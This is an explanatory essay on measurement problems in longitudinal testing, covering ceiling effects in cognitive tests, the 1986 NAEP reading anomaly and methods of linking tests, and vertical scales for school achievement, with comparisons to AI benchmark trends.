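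The linear mixed model assumes that a given change in a predictor always moves the score by the same amount. In *Misuse of the linear mixed model when evaluating risk factors*, Proust-Lima, Dartigues and Jacqmin-Gadda (2011) examined what happens when that is false. They compared the linear model with two models designed for bounded scores, using four cognitive tests from PAQUID, a long-running study of older people in south-western France. They also ran simulations to measure the type I error rate, which is how often a statistical test reports an effect that doesn't exist and is normally set at 5%. For some of the cognitive tests, the linear model inflated this rate dramatically, and it tended to mistake a predictor's effect on the level of the score for an effect on how the score changes over time. Philipps, who worked with Proust-Lima, puts the rate for MMSE data at up to 90%.

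A false-positive rate that high must come from bias, and recruiting more people makes it higher, because the bias stays the same while the standard errors shrink. To reject a true null hypothesis 90% of the time at the 5% level, the spurious effect has to be about 3.2 standard errors. A study a quarter of the size would have standard errors twice as large and would wrongly reject the null only about 37% of the time. According to teaching slides from SESSTIM, a French public health research group, the danger is greatest when the risk factor is associated with people's initial level, as education usually is.

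Researchers can try to correct for the ceiling effect by transforming the scores before measuring change, but they have to choose the transformation. One option, which Philipps describes, is the square root of the number of errors. *Brief cognitive assessment in a UK population sample* uses another, the logarithm of 31 minus the score, to calculate reference ranges from the scores of more than 12,000 people. The drop from 30 to 29 is 8.6 times as large as the drop from 12 to 11 on the square-root scale, and 13.5 times as large on the logarithmic scale. The choice can determine whether a decline appears to accelerate. If a patient scores 29, 26 and 21 at three equally spaced visits, the decline accelerates in the raw scores, is steady on the square-root scale and slows on the logarithmic scale.

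| Scale | Values at the three visits | Changes | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 29, 26, 21 | 3, 5 | accelerating |
| Square root of errors | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1 | steady |
| Logarithm of 31 minus the score | 0.69, 1.61, 2.30 | 0.92, 0.69 | slowing |

Both transformations correct for the ceiling in a reasonable way, and they disagree about acceleration.

### Estimating the curve from the data

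The remedy that Proust-Lima and colleagues recommend is to estimate the transformation along with everything else. Proust-Lima, Philipps and Liquet (2015), in *Estimation of Extended Mixed Models Using Latent Classes and Latent Processes*, describe the method and the software for it. A latent process model has two parts. The linear mixed model now describes an unobserved ability Λ(t) instead of the score, and a link function connects that ability to the score. If g is the curve that converts scores into the latent scale, then:

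g(score) = Λ(t) + ε

The only firm requirement is that g increases. It can be a straight line, which gives the ordinary model; the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which can take many shapes with few parameters; or a spline, which is a smooth curve built from short pieces. For the MMSE, Philipps used quadratic splines with pieces that join at scores of 0, 10, 20, 23, 26, 28 and 30. The joints are closest together near the top, where most of the data are.

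The software searches for the curve and regression coefficients that make the observed scores most probable. For each candidate curve, it converts the scores and calculates how well the converted scores fit a normal distribution around the predicted trajectories. It then adds a term for the steepness of the curve. Without this term, the best fit would be a nearly flat curve, which would convert all the scores to nearly the same value and leave almost no error.

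Setting the average starting level to zero and the variance of the measurement error to one fixes the curve's position and unit, the two things that Stevens's definition leaves free on an interval scale. The curve's shape comes instead from the assumptions that people's deviations are normally distributed, that measurement error is equally large at every level, and that the predictors have constant effects. Any other rising transformation of ability would break at least one of these assumptions, so the data can favour one shape over another. But steps on the resulting scale are equal because of the model's assumptions.

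A rough calculation shows normality at work. At their first visit, a quarter of the PAQUID participants scored 24 or less, half scored 27 or less and three quarters scored 28 or less. In a normal distribution, the lower quartile and the upper quartile are equally far from the median. If ability is normal, the three points from 24 to 27 must then cover as much ability as the single point from 27 to 28. (Scores are whole numbers, and the full model also uses repeated visits and predictors, so the ratio of three is only approximate.)

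But ability in an ageing population might not be normally distributed. In Philipps' PAQUID sample, 28.5% of people developed dementia during twenty years of follow-up, which could easily give ability a long lower tail. A model that assumes a normal distribution would attribute part of that tail to the test. The software can relax the assumption by dividing people into classes with separate trajectories, though it still assumes a normal distribution within each class.

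Philipps' results give some reason for concern because the estimated curve differed between populations, though it hardly changed with the regression model. It was closest to a straight line among patients with Alzheimer's disease and most sharply bent in a sample from Dijon. If the curve described only the test, it should be the same in every population. The test may really work differently in these groups, or the curve may reflect differences in how ability is distributed.

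Using a fixed curve, instead of estimating a new one for each sample, usually makes only a modest difference to findings about who declines faster. Philipps pooled data on 5,484 people from three cohorts and, 500 times, estimated the curve on 4,000 of them and applied it to the other 1,484. The regression coefficients were within 10% of those from a new curve estimated on the second group, except where the effect wasn't significant. The significance tests agreed in more than 90% of cases. This was an easy test because both groups came from the same pool. In a harder test, on general-population samples from two other cities, the differences were still modest, but the fixed curve seemed less suitable for people who already had dementia.

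Researchers can also compare how well several curves fit. *Midlife occupational cognitive requirements protect cognitive function in old age* does this for the MMSE using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Such a comparison can rule out a straight line, but it can't show that ability is normally distributed, because all the curves are based on that assumption.

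The version for several tests gives each test its own curve but treats them all as measures of the same ability. A test that is sensitive to early decline can then cover the range where the MMSE is nearly flat, but the shape of the ability scale still depends on the distributional assumptions.

Those assumptions are harder to defend for leading AI models than for older people in Bordeaux. PAQUID drew its participants at random from electoral rolls, whereas the best AI models at a given date are a few systems, many of them closely related, that companies chose to release. There is no reason to expect their abilities to follow a normal distribution, so this way of finding the curve has little basis.

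### Treating the top score as "at least this high"

A ceiling can also be a sharp cut-off. In *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008) simulated 200 people who took a test on five occasions. Average ability rose in a straight line from 7.5 to 12.5. They replaced every score above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling, fitted an ordinary growth model and repeated the exercise 500 times. The table gives the average estimates and the growth in the first and last intervals, which is calculated from the fitted curves.

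| Ceiling | At the maximum on the last occasion | Estimated total growth | First interval | Last interval | Samples in which a test correctly chose a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.01 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 95.4% |
| 15 | 18% | 4.75 | 1.24 | 1.05 | 34.2% |
| 14 | 29% | 4.52 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 43% | 4.16 | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0% |

With the lowest ceiling, growth seemed to slow by almost 40% between the first and last intervals, and the statistical test rejected the true straight line in favor of a curve in all 500 samples. Even when only 18% of people reached the maximum, and only at the end, the test gave the wrong result about two times in three. People who started high also seemed to improve less, because the estimated correlation between starting level and growth fell to −0.60 when the true correlation was zero. The estimates of total growth varied slightly less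 from sample to sample, so a researcher could not have detected the bias from their precision.

Leaving out the people who reached the ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because it removes the best performers. Treating their top scores as missing data also left the estimates biased. Wang and colleagues recommend a Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, which uses the one thing a top score does reveal: the person's true score is at least that high. If μ is the model's prediction for a person, s the standard deviation of the errors and c the ceiling, the two kinds of score enter the likelihood differently:

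score y below the ceiling: (1/s)·φ((y − μ)/s)

score at the ceiling: 1 − Φ((c − μ)/s)

φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal curve. With a ceiling of 13 and s = 1, someone with a predicted score of 12 has a 16% chance of reaching the maximum. For a prediction of 15 the chance is 98%, and for 20 it is practically 100%. A top score is therefore good evidence against 12, but hardly any evidence between 15 and 20.

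In the simulations, the Tobit growth model corrected the ceiling effect almost perfectly. With 43% of people at the maximum on the last occasion, it estimated total growth at 5.00 and recovered the straight line, though with slightly larger standard errors. But the simulated data met all the model's assumptions. The true scores were normally distributed, and the test measured them without distortion up to the cut-off. Wang and colleagues warn that the method can fail when true scores follow another distribution.

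They also applied it to real data from 608 adults, who heard the same list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as they could after each reading. By the fourth trial, 44% of the adults under 40 recalled every word, compared with 16% of those aged 60 or over. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a review that found ceiling effects in at least a quarter of word-list tasks with 9 to 15 items.

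The ordinary model put the average improvement at 3.57 words for the youngest group and 3.81 for the oldest, which would mean older people learned more. The Tobit model reversed the order, with 4.30 and 3.96. The reversal makes sense, but the evidence for it is thin because the Tobit estimates differ by only 0.34 words, with a standard error of about 0.24. The evidence that learning slowed is much stronger. For the youngest group, the corrected gains from one trial to the next are about 2.5, 1.4 and 0.4 words, compared with 2.3, 1.1 and 0.2 before the correction. So the ceiling accounts for only part of the measured slowdown, at least if words recalled are the right unit.

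The Tobit model is a poor match for the MMSE, which loses sensitivity well below its maximum score of 30. The model corrects only scores at the maximum, so it does not adjust a fall from 29 to 28. It has the same limitation with AI benchmarks. No AI model on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond list scored 100%, so a Tobit analysis of that list would reduce to ordinary regression and reproduce the slowdown in the raw scores.

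Ceilings distort some comparisons more than others. Koedel and Betts (2010), in *Value Added to What?*, studied value-added estimates, which judge teachers by how much their students' test scores improve. Ceilings had little influence on these estimates over a wide range of severity, but altered them significantly when they were nearly as severe as those of minimum-competency tests, which most students pass easily. Milder ceilings probably matter little because the estimates compare teachers with one another, so a distortion that affects all teachers similarly largely cancels out. A test for acceleration, however, compares gains made at different distances from the ceiling, so the ceiling distorts them unequally.

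### When nearly everyone is at the maximum

As more people reach the ceiling, the Tobit model's estimates rest on fewer exact scores and depend more on the share of people at the top. Suppose that this share is 50, 84.1, 97.7 and 99.87% on four occasions, and that the spread of true scores stays the same. If true scores are normally distributed, the average has risen by one standard deviation each time. If they follow a logistic distribution, which has heavier tails, the same shares imply that growth is accelerating, with gains of 1.67, 2.09 and 2.85 units.

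The data would provide little evidence for choosing between the two. Among 200 people, about 100, 32, 5 and 0 would score below the maximum on the four occasions, so the later occasions reveal almost nothing about the distribution. The first occasion shows the lower half of the distribution, including the weakest people, who reach the ceiling last. But that helps only if everyone improves by the same amount, and even then the part that matters for the third occasion contains only about five people.

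The spread of true scores may also change. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, some people improved faster than others, and the standard deviation of true scores grew from 2.24 to 2.69. When 97.7% of people are at the maximum, the average true score is two standard deviations above the ceiling, which is 4.5 points if the standard deviation is 2.24 and 5.4 points if it is 2.69. An analyst who doesn't know the spread therefore can't tell whether the average rose faster or the spread widened.

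Once all 200 people reach the maximum, the scores set only a lower limit on their ability, as a perfect score does in item response theory. If true scores are normally distributed and their average is less than about 2.2 standard deviations above the ceiling, all 200 people would reach the maximum less than 5% of the time. A growth model will often still give an estimate for that occasion, but only by extending the trend from earlier ones. A straight-line model cannot show acceleration, and a quadratic model's estimate of acceleration comes from the period before the ceiling.

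*Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of health questionnaires, reaches a similar conclusion about the method. Tobit models that allow for repeated measurements recovered the true effects only under specific assumptions, including a continuous underlying response and a true ceiling just beyond the measured range. The study recommends choosing an instrument without a ceiling where possible, because "design trumps analysis in most scenarios". For people or AI models that have already reached the top of one test, that means giving them a harder test and putting both sets of scores on the same scale.

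## The 1986 US reading scores: linking tests given in different years

Linking two tests means putting their results on one scale so that we can compare them. The link can fail even when the tests share questions. This happened with the 1986 reading results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US survey of schoolchildren.

NAEP tests new national samples of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds every few years, so its trends compare different children at the same age. Between 1984 and 1986, estimated reading performance fell sharply among 17-year-olds and less among 9-year-olds, while 13-year-olds improved slightly. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, describes the drop at age 17 as too drastic to be credible. NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend, and Digest of Education Statistics' *Percent of students at or above selected reading proficiency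 levels* (1999) goes straight from 1984 to 1988.

### The search for a cause

NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that scores in the other subjects looked normal, and that neither test publishers nor state officials had seen similar declines in reading. NAEP's staff considered whether the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing, had affected the scores.

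*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control, which left the many small changes NAEP had made to the assessment as possible causes. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three spread over the school year, and testing in four subjects. An outside panel found that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and that students had to answer more background questions. The reading questions had also moved to different places in the test booklets, next to different questions.

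A question's place matters because no student answers the whole test. NAEP groups its questions into blocks and makes booklets from many different combinations of two or three blocks. It then uses item response theory (IRT) to put all the answers on one scale. IRT assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the student's ability and the question's fixed properties. NAEP's *Context Effects* acknowledges that a question's position, its neighbours and the time limit always have some influence too. If a question moves to the end of a booklet, for example, tired or hurried students may get it wrong more often. A model that keeps the question's difficulty fixed will then underestimate their ability.

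*NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that one of the 15 panel members, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, thought the declines were real rather than caused by the test. She pointed to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics, which may have hurt weaker 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change that fast. The majority also suspected that the 1984 results were too high, because school reforms in 1983 might have caused more weak students to drop out, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds still in school.

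### Giving both versions in the same year

The existing data couldn't settle the argument because the students and the procedures had changed together:

observed change = change in reading ability + effect of the new procedures

To separate the two terms, NAEP gave the 1984 test to one sample of students in 1988 and the 1986 test to a comparable sample of the same age. The two samples should read equally well on average, so any difference between their scores, beyond sampling error, measures the effect of the procedures. Suppose the observed fall had been 10 points, and students in 1988 scored 8 points lower on the 1986 test than on the 1984 test. Only 2 points of the fall would then be a real decline, provided the procedures had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

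The results appeared in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), the report concluded that reading had declined only slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the old questions in a new context, but the report also said that the results "are not fully understood". *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends* (Zwick, 1992) likewise attributes the drop only "in part" to the order and context of the questions. The small decline at every age, which had fully reversed by 1988, could itself be leftover measurement error.

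The correction seems to have differed between groups, so adding the same number of points to everyone's score would not have repaired the 1986 results. Thirteen-year-olds had apparently improved before the correction and declined after it, so the new procedures must have raised their scores while lowering those of the other two age groups. The outside panel also found a much wider gap between strong and weak students in 1986 than in 1984, and suggested that these changes had hurt weaker students most.

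### Three ways to link two tests

The most direct way to link two tests is to give both to the same people. Differences in ability then cancel out, but practice or fatigue can affect scores on the second test, so researchers usually vary the order. Another design, which NAEP used in 1988, is to give each test to a separate, randomly chosen group. This avoids practice effects but requires more people, because the groups will differ slightly by chance.

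Neither design can directly compare the 17-year-olds of 1984 with those of 1986, because nobody can now give the new test to the earlier group at the same age. (AI models that are still available can take both an old and a new benchmark.) Trend studies therefore usually rely on questions that appear in both tests. If the later group does better on these common questions, the analyst concludes that it is more able and uses the difference to interpret the rest of the test.

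This design depends on the common questions working the same way both times. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* says they should represent the content of the whole test and appear in the same context each time. The 1986 reading assessment changed the context. A Florida reading test for third-graders had the same problem in 2006, when the common questions changed position. The Buros Institute investigated, found no suitable formula to correct for the move, and advised against rescoring the test.

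### Conditions for equating

Equating is the strictest form of linking and lets people use scores from two tests interchangeably. In 2000, the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland listed five conditions for it:

- The tests measure the same construct, meaning the same ability or body of knowledge.
- The tests are equally reliable, so their scores contain the same amount of random error.
- The conversion is symmetric: converting a score from test X to test Y and back again returns the original score. Ordinary regression fails here. If the tests correlate at 0.8, someone one standard deviation above average on X has a predicted score of 0.8 on Y, but predicting back from 0.8 gives 0.64 on X.
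- The conversion is equitable, so it makes no difference to a test taker of any ability which test they take.
- The conversion is the same in every population, such as boys and girls or 13- and 17-year-olds.

Equity is especially hard to achieve. If one test is less reliable, weak candidates should prefer it, because they need luck to reach the pass mark, and strong candidates should avoid it. Frederic Lord, who introduced this condition, proved in 1980 that under realistic assumptions two tests can meet it exactly only if both are free of error or are so alike that they need no conversion. Testing organisations therefore settle for an approximation. Kolen, who with Robert Brennan wrote a standard textbook on equating, recommends tight specifications for content and difficulty, so that statistical adjustments only have to correct small differences.

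Comparing group averages doesn't require as strict a link between tests as using individual scores interchangeably, but the conversion must still be stable. When two tests differ substantially in content, Kolen considers the link much weaker and dependent on strong statistical assumptions. A link estimated in one year might not hold in another because teaching has changed. Tests that get harder with each school grade don't meet the conditions for equating either.

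### A worked example with five common questions

An IRT scale needs a zero and a unit for ability, and a common choice is to give each year's students an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average is then 0 every year, however much the students have improved. The improvement appears instead as lower difficulty estimates for the questions that appear in both years' tests, because difficulty is measured relative to a more able group.

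Mean-sigma linking uses this shift to convert abilities from the year-2 scale to the year-1 scale:

ability on year-1 scale = A × ability on year-2 scale + B

A = (standard deviation of year-1 difficulties)/(standard deviation of year-2 difficulties)

B = (mean of year-1 difficulties) − A × (mean of year-2 difficulties)

A converts the unit, and B converts the zero point. Since the average year-2 student has an ability of 0 on the year-2 scale, B is also the estimated gain in average ability since year 1. The difficulties below are invented.

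| Common question | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2, if question 5 has leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | −1.44 | −1.44 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.00 | −0.24 | −0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A | | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| B (estimated gain) | | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Without a leak, the estimated gain is 0.30, and the spread of ability has grown by a quarter. Suppose question 5 has appeared in a popular practice book. If its discrimination is 1 on the year-1 scale, the leak raises the average student's chance of answering it correctly from 23% to 45%. The students are no better at anything else, yet the estimated gain more than doubles to 0.67.

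The leak lowers the mean difficulty, which would raise the estimated gain to 0.50 if A stayed at 1.25. It also moves the hardest question closer to the others, so the year-2 difficulties look less spread out and A rises to 1.67. If the easiest question had leaked instead and become easier by the same amount, the difficulties would be more spread out, A would fall to 0.94, and the estimated gain would be 0.38.

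### When common questions drift

Psychometricians call such a change in a question's properties drift. Plotting the year-2 difficulties against those from year 1 can reveal it. In the example, four questions lie exactly on a line and question 5 lies well below it. Dropping question 5 restores the correct values of A and B. With real data, sampling error scatters all the points, so a moderate drift in one of five questions is easy to miss. NAEP removes trend questions whose properties have changed a lot since previous assessments. In 1994, it treated three of its 195 long-term reading questions as new for this reason, according to Haertel.

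It isn't always clear whether a question that becomes easier should count as drift. Kolen describes a NAEP science question about acid rain that became easier over several assessments, presumably because the subject was in the news and not because students knew more science overall. But knowing about acid rain is still part of knowing science. The statistician Harvey Goldstein argued that if some questions become easier over time and others harder, measuring absolute trends may not be useful. He preferred relative comparisons, such as whether the gap between boys and girls is narrowing.

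A plot of difficulties can't reveal drift that affects all the common questions equally. If all five questions in the example leaked and became easier by one unit on the year-1 scale, their difficulties would still lie exactly on a line. A would still be 1.25, but the estimated gain would be 1.30 instead of 0.30. Testing more students or using a better-fitting model wouldn't expose the error. A change that makes every question harder, such as greater time pressure, is just as hard to distinguish from a fall in ability, which is why NAEP needed an experiment to explain its 1986 results. Public exposure can make questions easier. *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (Stedman, 2009) notes that scores in the 1970s were higher on NAEP questions that had already been released.

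### Errors along a chain of tests

A long trend usually links several tests in a chain, the second to the first, the third to the second and so on. Each link adds error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations of ability, the total after nine links has a standard error of 0.05 × √9, or 0.15. Errors that all go in the same direction build up faster. If leaks inflate every link by 0.03, nine links add 0.27 standard deviations. *Robust IRT Scaling* (2021), which examines a licensing exam with data from 1992 to 2014, raises the same concern that drift may accumulate over the years.

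Testing more students reduces only part of this error. Suppose the common questions drift independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 36 common questions, their average drift has a standard error of 0.3/√36, or 0.05, even with millions of students. Reducing that error requires more common questions or more stable ones.

The accumulated error matters most for claims about total growth. Checking for acceleration means comparing the gains in two successive intervals, so the result depends mainly on the links for those intervals. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.05, the difference between the gains has a standard error of about 0.07. If the first gain is a typical 0.20, the second would have to be about 70% larger for the difference to reach two standard errors, even if linking were the only source of error.

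Different kinds of linking error also produce different false patterns. Suppose true ability grows by 0.20 in each of five intervals, and the third link contains an error.

| Error | Measured gains | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | steady growth |
| B is 0.15 too high | 0.20, 0.20, 0.35, 0.20, 0.20 | a single jump |
| A is a third too large | 0.20, 0.20, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | a lasting acceleration |

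(The last row assumes that the new unit applies to the whole third gain and that the later links are correct.)

An error in B shifts every later result by the same amount, so measured growth returns to its old rate after one interval. But if the faulty link is the most recent one, nobody has seen that return yet, and the jump looks like the start of an acceleration. An error in A is worse because it stretches or shrinks every later gain. In the worked example, the leak of the hardest question raised A from 1.25 to 1.67, which would inflate all later growth by a third. The leak of the easiest question would shrink later growth by a quarter, which would look like a lasting slowdown. In both cases the first gain is also too large.

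The 1986 reading results would have produced a different false pattern, because NAEP did not carry their error forward into later years. Education Week (1990) reported that 17-year-olds improved between 1984 and 1988, but including the original 1986 figures would have appeared to show a sharp fall followed by a sharp recovery. As with Grok 4's score on GPQA Diamond, an error in the middle of three results counts double, so a 1986 average that was 10 points too low would add 20 points to the apparent acceleration.

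NAEP now tests major changes in advance by running the old and new procedures side by side, as it did in 1988, in what it calls a bridge study. When it modernised its long-term trend assessment in 2004, the two versions differed by only a few points, and NAEP published both sets of results. But a few points can matter for a trend. According to LA School Report, the latest reading scores were up 7 points since 2022 for 9-year-old boys and 1 point for girls.

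After the 1986 failure, the 1990 report recommended a simpler rule: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP has kept its long-term trend assessment largely separate and stable since then, and *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) describes breaks in trends as rare for NAEP and common for state tests. But a test can't stay the same forever. NAEP ended its long-term science trend after 1999 because much of the content was seriously out of date. AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner, so a long record of AI progress needs many more links between tests.

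## School achievement across grades: scales that disagree on whether growth slows

NAEP compares different children at the same age, so its long-term tests can stay almost the same. To follow children as they get older, schools need harder tests each year, because a good test for third-graders is too easy for most eighth-graders. A vertical scale puts the scores from all these tests on one scale, so researchers can ask, for example, whether children learn more between third and fourth grade than between seventh and eighth. Anyone who joins old, easy AI benchmarks to new, hard ones faces much the same problem. Researchers usually find that children's growth slows with age, but the size of the slowdown, and sometimes its existence, depends on how the testers built the scale.

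### Three ways to build the scale

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the oldest method in 1925. It assumes that ability follows a normal distribution within each grade. Suppose third- and fourth-graders take the same short test, and 79% of third-graders but only 50% of fourth-graders score below 20. In a normal distribution, 79% corresponds to 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and 50% to the average itself. Suppose also that 34% of third-graders and 16% of fourth-graders score below 14, which is 0.4 and 1 standard deviations below their averages. A given score represents the same ability in both grades, so if μ and σ are the fourth grade's average and standard deviation in third-grade units:

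0.8 = μ + 0 × σ

−0.4 = μ − 1 × σ

The solution is μ = 0.8 and σ = 1.2, so fourth-graders are 0.8 standard deviations ahead and their abilities are 20% more spread out. In practice, analysts use 10 or 20 scores instead of two and check that the points lie on a straight line. They then link fourth grade to fifth in the same way, and so on. Tong and Kolen (2010) note in *Scaling* that the choice of points can affect the resulting scale.

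Analysts using item response theory (IRT) can scale each grade separately and link neighbouring grades through shared questions, as NAEP links different years, or they can fit one model to all grades at once. Briggs's *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* tests both methods on simulated answers from 1,000 students in each of grades 3 to 6. Each student takes 20 questions, and neighbouring grades share 10. The true gains between successive grades are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 logits. Linking grade by grade gives 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40, and the single model gives 0.81, 0.57 and 0.40. IRT can therefore recover a real slowdown, at least when the answers follow the model exactly, as these simulated answers do.

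The Iowa Tests of Basic Skills use a method named after Albert Hieronymus. Students in every grade take the same test, which covers the whole range, and the developers then choose a scale value for each grade's median score. They expect yearly growth to slow and differences between students to widen, so they build a scale with those properties. The slowdown in Iowa scores therefore can't count as evidence that learning slows.

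### The dispute of the 1980s

In 1981, the publisher of the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, a series of American school tests, replaced Thurstone's method with IRT. On Thurstone scales, the spread of scores tends to widen from grade to grade. On the new scale it narrowed, a pattern that became known as scale shrinkage. Between first and twelfth grade, the standard deviation fell from 85 to 55 points in reading and from 158 to 20 in mathematics computation (Yen 1986, reprinted in Ballou 2009, *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*).

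The next table gives some of the yearly gains in points and in standard deviations, using the combined spread of the two grades.

| Grades | Reading, points | Reading, standard deviations | Mathematics, points | Mathematics, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 91 | 1.12 | 186 | 1.50 |
| 2 to 3 | 43 | 0.60 | 67 | 1.07 |
| 3 to 4 | 30 | 0.48 | 33 | 0.83 |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 0.32 | 14 | 0.63 |
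| 7 to 8 | 13 | 0.23 | 7 | 0.30 |
| 11 to 12 | 5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Growth slows much more in points than in standard deviations. In mathematics, the gain from fifth to sixth grade is about a fifth of the gain from second to third in points, but about three fifths in standard deviations. Much of the slowdown in points therefore comes from the shrinking spread of scores.

The spread also matters because it shows whether weaker students are falling further behind or catching up. H. D. Hoover, who helped develop the Iowa tests, argued in 1984 that grade equivalents were the most appropriate scores for elementary schools. A grade equivalent is the grade whose average student gets the same score, so average growth is one unit per year by definition.

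In Yen's mathematics data, the gap between weaker and stronger students shrinks from second to fifth grade on the IRT scale but grows in grade equivalents. In second grade, students one standard deviation below and above the average score 499 and 653, which correspond to grades 1.6 and 3.3. The gap is 154 points, or 1.7 grades. In fifth grade, they score 675 and 723, which correspond to grades 4.0 and 7.3. The gap is then 48 points, or 3.3 grades.

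This reversal doesn't require any error in the data. *Grade equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth*, a report from the testing organisation ACT, assumes that average ability grows more and more slowly and that the spread within each grade stays constant. The spread of grade equivalents then increases markedly, because when the average student gains little in a year, a small difference in ability equals several years of growth.

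When Yen and George Burket compared Thurstone and IRT scaling again in 1997, the evidence for shrinkage was mixed. Tong and Kolen list the 1997 study among several in which the spread on IRT scales rose and fell irregularly. They also list *A comparison of developmental scales based on Thurstone methods and item response theory* (Williams, Pommerich and Thissen, 1998), which used North Carolina mathematics tests. There was less controversy about growth, because average gains tend to slow on both kinds of scale.

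If ability is normally distributed in every grade and the IRT model is correct, the two methods should produce roughly the same scale, apart from differences in unit, zero point and measurement error. A large disagreement suggests that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

### Why the spread might shrink

One explanation is measurement error near the floor and ceiling of a test. The variance of estimated abilities includes both real differences and errors:

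observed variance = true variance + error variance

The usual estimates of student ability don't pull students towards the average. With these estimates, on a test of 20 equally difficult questions, getting two right instead of one raises a student's estimated ability by 0.75 logits in the one-parameter model. Getting 11 right instead of 10 raises it by only 0.20. If many young children score near the floor, a lucky guess can therefore change their estimates a lot. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 in two successive grades, but the typical error falls from 1 to 0.5 because the second test suits its students better. The observed standard deviation then falls from 1.41 to 1.12, although true ability varies as much in the second grade as in the first.

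Camilli (1988), in *Scale Shrinkage and the Estimation of Latent Distribution Parameters*, examined a related pattern, in which the spread of scores shrinks between fall and spring of the same school year. Camilli concluded that this shrinkage is sometimes predictable even when a test measures a single ability, and that it depends largely on how well the questions match the students' level. A poor match increases random error and bias, and produces more perfect and zero scores, from which ability can't be estimated.

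*Increasing item complexity* (Yen, 1985) proposed that shrinkage could also arise because harder questions are more complex. For example, suppose that early questions test one skill and later ones test the average of two skills, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between the two skills is 0.5, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.87, because students who are strong in one skill are often weaker in the other. An IRT model with a single ability would show less spread in the later grades, even though students had not become more equal in either skill.

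The two explanations need different remedies. Better-matched tests would reduce the error at the floor and ceiling, but they would still measure two skills instead of one.

### Eight scales from the same answers

In *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008) built eight scales from the same answers to Colorado's reading tests by combining two IRT models, two ways of linking the tests and two ways of estimating students' abilities. The data covered about 56,000 students in each combination of grade and year. Using the same answers shows how much the method matters, which can't be learned by comparing scales for different tests because the tests and students also differ.

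The maximum likelihood estimate is the ability that makes a student's answers most probable. The expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate also takes account of how ability is distributed in the group, which pulls each estimate towards the average. For each estimator, the table gives the range of gains across the four scales, in standard deviations. The figures for the last two intervals are calculated from the published averages and spreads.

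| Grades | EAP scales | Maximum likelihood scales |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0.44–0.51 | 0.31–0.36 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.37–0.42 | 0.34–0.37 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.18–0.25 | 0.14–0.22 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.06–0.12 |

All eight scales show much less growth at the end than at the beginning. But from the first interval to the second, growth slows on all four EAP scales and holds steady or rises slightly on all four maximum likelihood scales. Someone with data for only grades 3 to 5 might or might not have found a slowdown, depending on the estimation method, which few readers of a growth chart would notice.

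The likely reason is that the third-grade test had only 48 questions, compared with about 84 in the later grades. A shorter test has more measurement error, which widens the spread of maximum likelihood estimates. Dividing the first gain by this wider spread makes it look smaller. In scale units, none of the eight scales shows faster growth in the second interval, though on one the two gains are practically equal.

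Changes in the spread of scores were less consistent across the eight scales than growth was. Between grades 3 and 7, the spread shrank by 17 to 32% on four scales. On the other four, the change ranged from a 6% decrease to a 16% increase. Researchers could therefore produce or avoid this narrowing, called scale shrinkage, by choosing a different scale for the same answers.

Kim (2007), in *A comparison of calibration methods and proficiency estimators for creating IRT vertical scales*, also found that gains measured in standard deviations were larger with EAP than with maximum likelihood. But in Kim's data the spread of scores narrowed about as much with every estimator, so the choice of estimator can't fully explain the shrinkage. Growth also differed by subject, with vocabulary growing less than reading comprehension and science, but more steadily.

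Tong and Kolen compared several of these choices in a 2007 study with real and simulated data. Growth was nearly the same whether they scored students by the number of correct answers or by the full pattern of answers. The choice of ability estimator made more difference. When the IRT model didn't hold, linking separately scaled grades was more accurate than fitting all grades at once.

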